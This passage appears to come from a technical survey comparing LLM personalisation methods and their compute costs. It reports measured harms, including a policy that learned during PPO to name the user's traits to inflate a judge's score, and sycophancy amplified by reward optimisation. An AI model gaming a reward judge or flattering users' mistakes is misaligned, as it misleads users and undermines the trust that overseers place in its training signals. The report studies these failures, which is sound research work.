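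In both analyses, the developer still has to choose N. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) presents HedgeTune, a procedure for finding the best selection strength, and reports clear gains over standard best-of-N. Choosing N separately for each user would be harder because the true scores are unknown.

### Which harms researchers have measured

Most of this evidence comes from general judges. The table separates measured harms from those that are only inferences for a personal judge.

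| Harm | Best-of-N | PPO and GRPO | RFT and online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality falls as the judge's score rises | Measured with general judges | Measured with general judges | Inferred from best-of-N and offline DPO |
| Naming the user's traits to gain a higher score | Inferred | Seen in PPO, with a judge that reads user profiles | Inferred |
| Agreeing with the user's mistakes | Measured with general judges | Measured with general judges and selected rubrics | Inferred |
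| Applying preferences where they don't belong | Inferred from prompted models | Inferred from prompted models | Inferred from prompted models |
| Unsafe or badly reasoned responses | Inferred from tests of personal judges | Inferred from tests of personal judges | Inferred from tests of personal judges |

Zhang and He report the closest measurement for judges of personal writing. Among responses to the same query, some judges tended to score worse responses higher, and selecting by score could do worse than choosing at random.

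*Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that exploited a judge that reads user profiles. During PPO, the policy learned to add a short notice naming the user's traits, which raised its score much more than it improved the answer. The paper gives an illustrative case but doesn't report how often this happened. The judge was trained on pooled data in which language models wrote and graded the responses, so the case doesn't show how a judge fitted to one person's choices would behave.

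Even so, the researchers' 7-billion-parameter model won 53.1% of comparisons with GPT-4o on a personalisation benchmark after PPO, compared with 38.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 37.6% after DPO. They then used a judge that writes a critique before scoring helpfulness, personalisation and naturalness, and had the policy revise its answers in response. This raised the win rate to 64.1%. Because they changed the judge and added revised answers at the same time, it isn't clear how much of the gain came from less exploitation of the judge.

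### Flattery rewarded as taste

Flattery is a special problem for personal judges because rewarding it may not be a prediction error. If a user tends to choose responses that agree with them, an accurate judge will reward agreement, even when the user is mistaken. More data would only make the judge better at predicting this preference.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives when optimisation makes a policy agree with users' errors more often. Under the KL-penalised objective, this happens exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher among agreeing responses than among correcting ones. Suppose the policy agrees with a mistake half the time, and the judge scores every agreeing response one point higher than every correcting one. At β = 1, the optimal policy agrees 73% of the time. Best-of-four sampling returns an agreeing response 94% of the time.

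To measure how often reward models favour agreement over correction, one study sampled 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or wrongly challenged a right one. Public reward models scored the agreeing responses higher on average for 30 to 40% of these prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N sampling increased agreement as N grew, while on the others agreement fell. A PPO-trained model was also more sycophantic than its starting model.

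Shapira and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the problem is worse when people judge answers to their own prompts, because they may believe the false claim in the prompt. If they are right, a judge trained on a user's own conversations would be riskier than one fitted to a questionnaire that someone else wrote. Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty (one point in the example above) from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false claim. This requires detecting such agreement reliably, which is difficult when the user only implies a belief.

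*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons not to overstate the role of human choices. In three public datasets, the preferred response was more often the more validating one, but only by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and ties were the most common result. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, with exceptions such as a 23.4-point margin for mistaken moral or interpersonal claims in Chatbot Arena. These are averages over many people, so a particular user could reward flattery much more.

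The same researchers tested whether a judge's instructions can introduce the problem. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO against rubrics that emphasised or suppressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the emphasising rubrics and 36.9% with the suppressing ones. The gap had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10. The researchers had picked the 20 values they tested because these were likely to show the effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised agreement and sometimes lowered it. Still, a personal judge that heavily weights "supportive" responses could have a similar effect.

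Putting a user profile in the prompt had a larger effect, without any training. Across 14 models, a matching profile placed directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Another person's profile made little difference. Many of the personalised policies described earlier also receive a profile, so training against a flawed judge could add to this effect.

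### Preferences applied where they do not belong

A user's genuine preference can be irrelevant to their request. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to help them sleep. The paper's benchmark, RPEval, tests whether a model correctly chooses between ignoring a preference, taking it into account and following it entirely.

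When the right decision was to ignore the preference, people were correct 86% of the time and the four models between 6% and 38%. GPT-5 scored 12%. The smallest model scored lowest, although Feng and colleagues say that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. When there were several preferences, models handled every one correctly in only 2 to 6% of cases, compared with 73% for people. Feng and colleagues also tested a method based on what the user would have written if they had wanted the preference applied. In one test, it raised the share of preferences handled correctly from 40% to 52%.

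*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) measures over-personalisation in systems that store and retrieve facts about a user. Its 1,700 questions, based on 20 speakers' long conversations, test for irrelevant personal references, sycophancy and repetition. Adding memory to a model lowered its score by 26.2% to 61.1%. For GPT-4o mini, the score for resisting false factual claims fell from 81.0 to between 37.8 and 44.4, depending on the memory system. Simple retrieval generally lowered scores less than more elaborate systems did.

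Hu and colleagues designed many of these questions so that personal information would be useless or misleading, which gives a model without memory an advantage. The figures therefore don't show how often over-personalisation occurs in ordinary use. They also concern information in the prompt, not training or selection by a personal judge.

But the same fault could easily arise with a personal judge. FaRM keeps a user's weight for each quality the same whatever the question. If a user's weight on humour is 0.5, an answer rated 4.5 for humour gains 1.5 points over one rated 1.5, even when the user asks how to arrange a funeral. P-GenRM's judge reduces this risk by setting new weights for each request. A developer could also turn off best-of-N or a user's adapter when a request calls for a neutral answer, but the system would first have to recognise such requests, which the models in RPEval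 did poorly.

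## What each method costs per user and per query

The developer's costs come from collecting the user's choices, fitting a reward model to them, training and storing a policy, and answering each query. The first three arise once per user, and again if the user's taste changes, while the fourth grows with use. Best-of-N sampling avoids the cost of training a policy, but each query costs more than it does with methods that train one.

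| Method | Needs a judge? | Models used in training the policy | Stored for each user | Work per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Yes | None | The personal part of the judge | N responses and N scores |
| Offline DPO | No | Policy, reference model | Adapter or full policy | One response |
| RFT | Yes | Policy, judge | Adapter or full policy | One response |
| Online DPO | Yes | Policy, reference model, judge | Adapter or full policy | One response |
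| GRPO | Yes | Policy, reference model, judge | Adapter or full policy | One response |
| PPO | Yes | Policy, value network, reward model, reference model | Adapter or full policy | One response |

These models do not always have to be in memory together. RFT and online DPO can generate the candidates, judge them and update the policy in separate stages, so the judge can be unloaded before the update. Bai and colleagues ran their version of online DPO in stages, with adapters, on four 40 GB graphics cards. Adapters also remove the need for a second copy of the model, because switching the adapter off gives the reference model.

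### Collecting choices and fitting the judge

A questionnaire takes the user the same amount of time whichever method learns from the answers. If reading four responses and picking one takes 30 seconds, 50 questions take 25 minutes. Thonet and colleagues found that RFT with FaRM still performed well with only 16 training items, which would take eight minutes at the same rate. A developer who also wants to tune settings or check the results for each user needs more than 16 choices from that user.

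Fitting FaRM for all eight ELIP users takes 7 seconds on a CPU, compared with 50 minutes on an A100 for ordinary reward models. FaRM's time doesn't include rating the responses, which the developer does once for all users. Rating each of ELIP's 400 responses on the 20 qualities takes 8,000 ratings.

FaRM takes much less computation to fit than to use, because every new candidate must be rated. Choosing among ten candidates requires 200 passes through the rating model, and the 2,500 candidates that RFT drew for each ELIP user required 50,000. Each pass takes much less computation than generating a response, because the model reads the text in parallel and returns a single rating.

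Setting up the per-user judges of Zhang and He can take much longer than training them, because the policy has to write the headlines first. Training took 19 milliseconds per sample on an H100 graphics processor, so one pass through 2,400 headlines would take about 46 seconds. At the measured 1.5 seconds each, generating 3,000 headlines one at a time would take 75 minutes, though batching would be much faster. Best-of-N can therefore be slow to set up even though it leaves the policy unchanged.

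### Memory and time in training

PPO uses the most memory because it holds four models. It trains the policy and the value network, and keeps the reward model and the reference model frozen. A common rule of thumb for full training is 16 bytes per parameter, which covers the weights, their gradients and the optimiser's running averages. A frozen model needs about two bytes per parameter. By this rule, if each model has 3 billion parameters, the two trained models need 96 GB and the two frozen ones add 12 GB. In the FaST experiments, PPO needed two A100s, while every other method ran on one. Thonet and colleagues do not report how long the policies took to train.

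Two other studies measured how much memory and time the extra models take. In *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025), PPO used 41.4 GB of memory on each of eight A100s. A variant that replaced the reward model and the trained value network with one frozen value model used 27.5 GB and took half as long per batch. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) also stopped updating the value network, which shortened each training step from 582 to 421 seconds and reduced memory use from 32.4 to 23.0 GB per processor. A run of 300 steps then took 281 GPU-hours instead of 388, but training the value network beforehand had taken about 900. This saves compute overall only if many runs share the network, and a value network trained on one person's rewards may not suit anyone else.

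GRPO removes the value network but still has to generate responses one token at a time. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) identifies this as the main bottleneck for both PPO and GRPO. Offline DPO avoids this bottleneck by training on existing text, which it can process in parallel.

*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) tested PPO, GRPO and REBEL on mathematics problems using four H100 GPUs. Like DPO, REBEL updates the policy on two responses at once. The memory figures are peak use as a share of available memory.

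| Policy size | PPO | GRPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 10.8 hours, 43% | 15.0 hours, 42% | 10.3 hours, 63% |
| 3 billion | 13.6 hours, 55% | 18.3 hours, 50% | 12.9 hours, 74% |
| 7 billion | 20.5 hours, 93% | 20.2 hours, 78% | 14.7 hours, 99% |

GRPO saved little memory with the smaller models and took longer than PPO, partly because it generated two responses per prompt. REBEL used the most memory at every size, so updating on pairs can use more memory than a value network does. None of the methods needed a reward model because a program checked the answers in these experiments, but a personal judge would add to all three figures.

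A method's implementation can affect memory use and running time as much as the method itself. In a small experiment in *OR Else* (2026), GRPO used about 4 GB of memory and PPO used 5.5 to 6 GB, but GRPO took the longest. It generated two responses per prompt and repeatedly moved the reward model between the GPU and ordinary memory.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) found in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that whether PPO or GRPO needs less computation depends on how many responses go into each update. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to complete tasks by running commands on a computer. PPO with 128 responses per update performed as well as GRPO with 512, and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With 2,048 responses per update, the two performed equally well and GRPO used 18–29% less computation. Personalisation is likely to involve few responses per update, which seems to favour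 PPO. However, PPO's value network in this experiment had been trained in advance and could see each task's grading tests. A personal value network would have no comparable information about the user.

The closest comparison for offline DPO is supervised fine-tuning. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) estimates that three passes through its training data took 11.0 hours with supervised fine-tuning and 32.6 hours with DPO, both using adapters on one H100. A rough count of operations gives a similar ratio. Per parameter and token, running a model takes about two operations and updating it takes about six. Supervised fine-tuning updates the policy on one response, which takes six operations. DPO updates it on two responses and also runs both through the reference model, which takes 16 operations, or 2.7 times as many. If the preference pairs are fixed, the developer can save and reuse the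 reference model's probabilities, which lowers the ratio to two on later passes.

RFT's updates take the same compute as supervised fine-tuning, so most of its compute goes to generating candidates. With 50 ELIP questions and the FaST settings, RFT generated 2,500 responses per user, online DPO generated 500, and offline DPO generated none. PPO made 100 passes through the questions, so it must have generated at least 5,000 responses per user.

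### When training becomes cheaper than selection

Suppose that generating a response takes one unit of compute and scoring it takes another. A trained policy uses one unit per query, while best-of-16 uses 32 because it generates and scores 16 candidates. Training a policy for a user therefore saves 31 units per query, and it reduces total compute once the user has asked enough queries for these savings to exceed the compute used in training.

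Suppose the developer trains a policy by RFT, with 64 prompts, 16 candidates per prompt and five rounds. Generating and scoring the 5,120 candidates takes 10,240 units. If updating the weights takes another 2,000, the total is 12,240. Best-of-16 uses 31 more units per query than the trained policy, so training breaks even after about 395 queries. If scoring takes almost no compute, training uses 7,120 units and best-of-16 adds only 15 per query, which raises the break-even point to about 475 queries.

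The table keeps the cost of RFT the same and changes the number of candidates that best-of-N uses per query.

| Candidates per query | Break-even if scoring costs one unit | Break-even if scoring is free |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,749 queries | 2,374 queries |
| 8 | 816 | 1,018 |
| 16 | 395 | 475 |
| 64 | 97 | 114 |

The break-even point depends far more on the number of candidates than on the cost of scoring, because both methods score candidates. Even if scoring were the only cost, RFT would still break even with best-of-16 after 320 queries.

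Measured scoring times vary widely relative to generation times. In Zhang and He, scoring a headline with a small reward model took 2.3 milliseconds, about 1/650 of the time needed to generate it. In tests by Ma and colleagues, scoring with an 8-billion-parameter reward model took almost four times as long as generating for short texts, but only about a fifth as long for long answers. These ratios would put the break-even point at about 475 queries for the headlines, 350 for the short texts and 445 for the long answers.

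The compute needed to update the weights is less certain. Zhang and He measured 59 milliseconds per training sample, or 0.04 units if a response takes 1.5 seconds to generate. Five passes through the 64 winners in each of five rounds would take about 63 units. But Ma and colleagues generated short texts in large batches at about 10 milliseconds each, and at that speed the same updates would take about 9,300 units. If scoring took no compute, the break-even point would be about 345 queries in the first case and 960 in the second. These measurements come from different models and machines, so the range is only a rough guide.

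Other training methods can break even sooner. If offline DPO needed only the 2,000 units for updates, it would break even after 65 queries. Online DPO with two candidates per prompt would use 1,280 units for generating and scoring. If its updates used 2.7 times as many units as RFT's, the total would be about 6,600 units, and it would break even after about 215 queries.

Changing tastes favour selection over RFT, because RFT needs 395 queries to make up for the units used in training. Someone who asks ten questions a day reaches that number in 40 days, while someone who asks two needs more than six months. If the first user's taste changes every 30 days, best-of-16 adds 9,300 units in that time, less than the 12,240 needed to retrain. Both methods need an updated judge, but only RFT needs a new policy. Training the existing policy for two more rounds would take about 4,900 units, which best-of-16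 would add in 158 queries. However, restarting from the original policy was more reliable in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues.

A developer can also use best-of-N only for queries where the user's taste matters. If one query in four is like this, RFT becomes cheaper after the user has sent about 1,580 queries. All these calculations assume that both methods give equally good responses, which they did not in the FaST experiments.

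### Serving many users

With a million users, storage becomes a serious constraint. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 GB at two bytes per parameter, so a separate copy for each user would take up 14 petabytes. A rank-8 adapter for four 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in each of the model's 32 layers holds 8.4 million numbers, or about 17 MB, so a million adapters would take up 17 terabytes. FaRM's 20 weights need only 80 bytes per user, or 80 MB in total. Best-of-N does not always need so little storage, since Zhang and He's judges also use a separate adapter for each user.

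Adapters also make it practical to serve many users from the same machine. The server can process several users' requests together with the shared weights, then add each user's correction separately. It has to load each user's adapter first, but at 10 GB per second a 17 MB adapter loads in less than two milliseconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for a full 14 GB model.

A server can generate the candidates for best-of-16 in parallel, so the user doesn't necessarily wait 16 times as long, but the extra candidates use capacity that could serve other people. The user also has to wait for the longest candidate to finish and for the judge to choose, whereas a trained policy can stream its answer. The delay also depends on the judge. In Zhang and He, a prompted language model that compared 30 headlines in a knockout took 1.63 seconds per query, about 33 times as long as the trained reward model.

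The judge also has to stay in memory while the system is in use, whereas a trained policy can answer queries without one. Ma and colleagues tested 8-billion-parameter reward models that needed about 21 GB, while their small ranker, which takes the policy's hidden states as input, needed 1 GB.

Zhang and He suggest generating candidates in advance or sharing them between users. A server could store 16 answers to a common question and let each user's judge choose among them. With FaRM, it could store the 20 ratings as well, so each choice would require only a little arithmetic. But shared candidates can't use examples of the user's writing, which greatly improved the candidates in Zhang and He's tests.

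### Private data and closed models

Thonet and colleagues argue that training a separate model for each user has a privacy advantage, because the user's choices can stay on the device used for training. They suggest adapters could make this possible on modest hardware, but their experiments used A100s and so do not show that a phone or laptop could do the training. Offline DPO seems the easiest to run locally, since it needs neither a judge nor new candidates, while PPO is the hardest because of its memory use.

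Selecting among candidate responses could keep the user's questionnaire choices private without training a policy on the device. The developer would send the questionnaire with its ratings already computed, and the device would fit FaRM's weights in about a second. For each query, a server would return several candidates with their ratings, and the device would pick one. The server would see the query but not the user's questionnaire choices or weights. This would use more bandwidth, and the FaST experiments did not include it.

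Readable weights also make the system easier to adjust. Thonet and colleagues propose letting users opt out of qualities they don't want the system to use. With best-of-N, setting a weight to zero takes effect on the next query, whereas a policy already trained with that weight would have to be retrained.

Best-of-N is the only one of these methods that can personalise a model whose provider offers only text output and no fine-tuning. The developer pays for every candidate but can run the judge separately. Training a smaller open model instead makes each query cheaper but may give worse answers, so whether that model can do the job matters more than how many queries it takes to break even.
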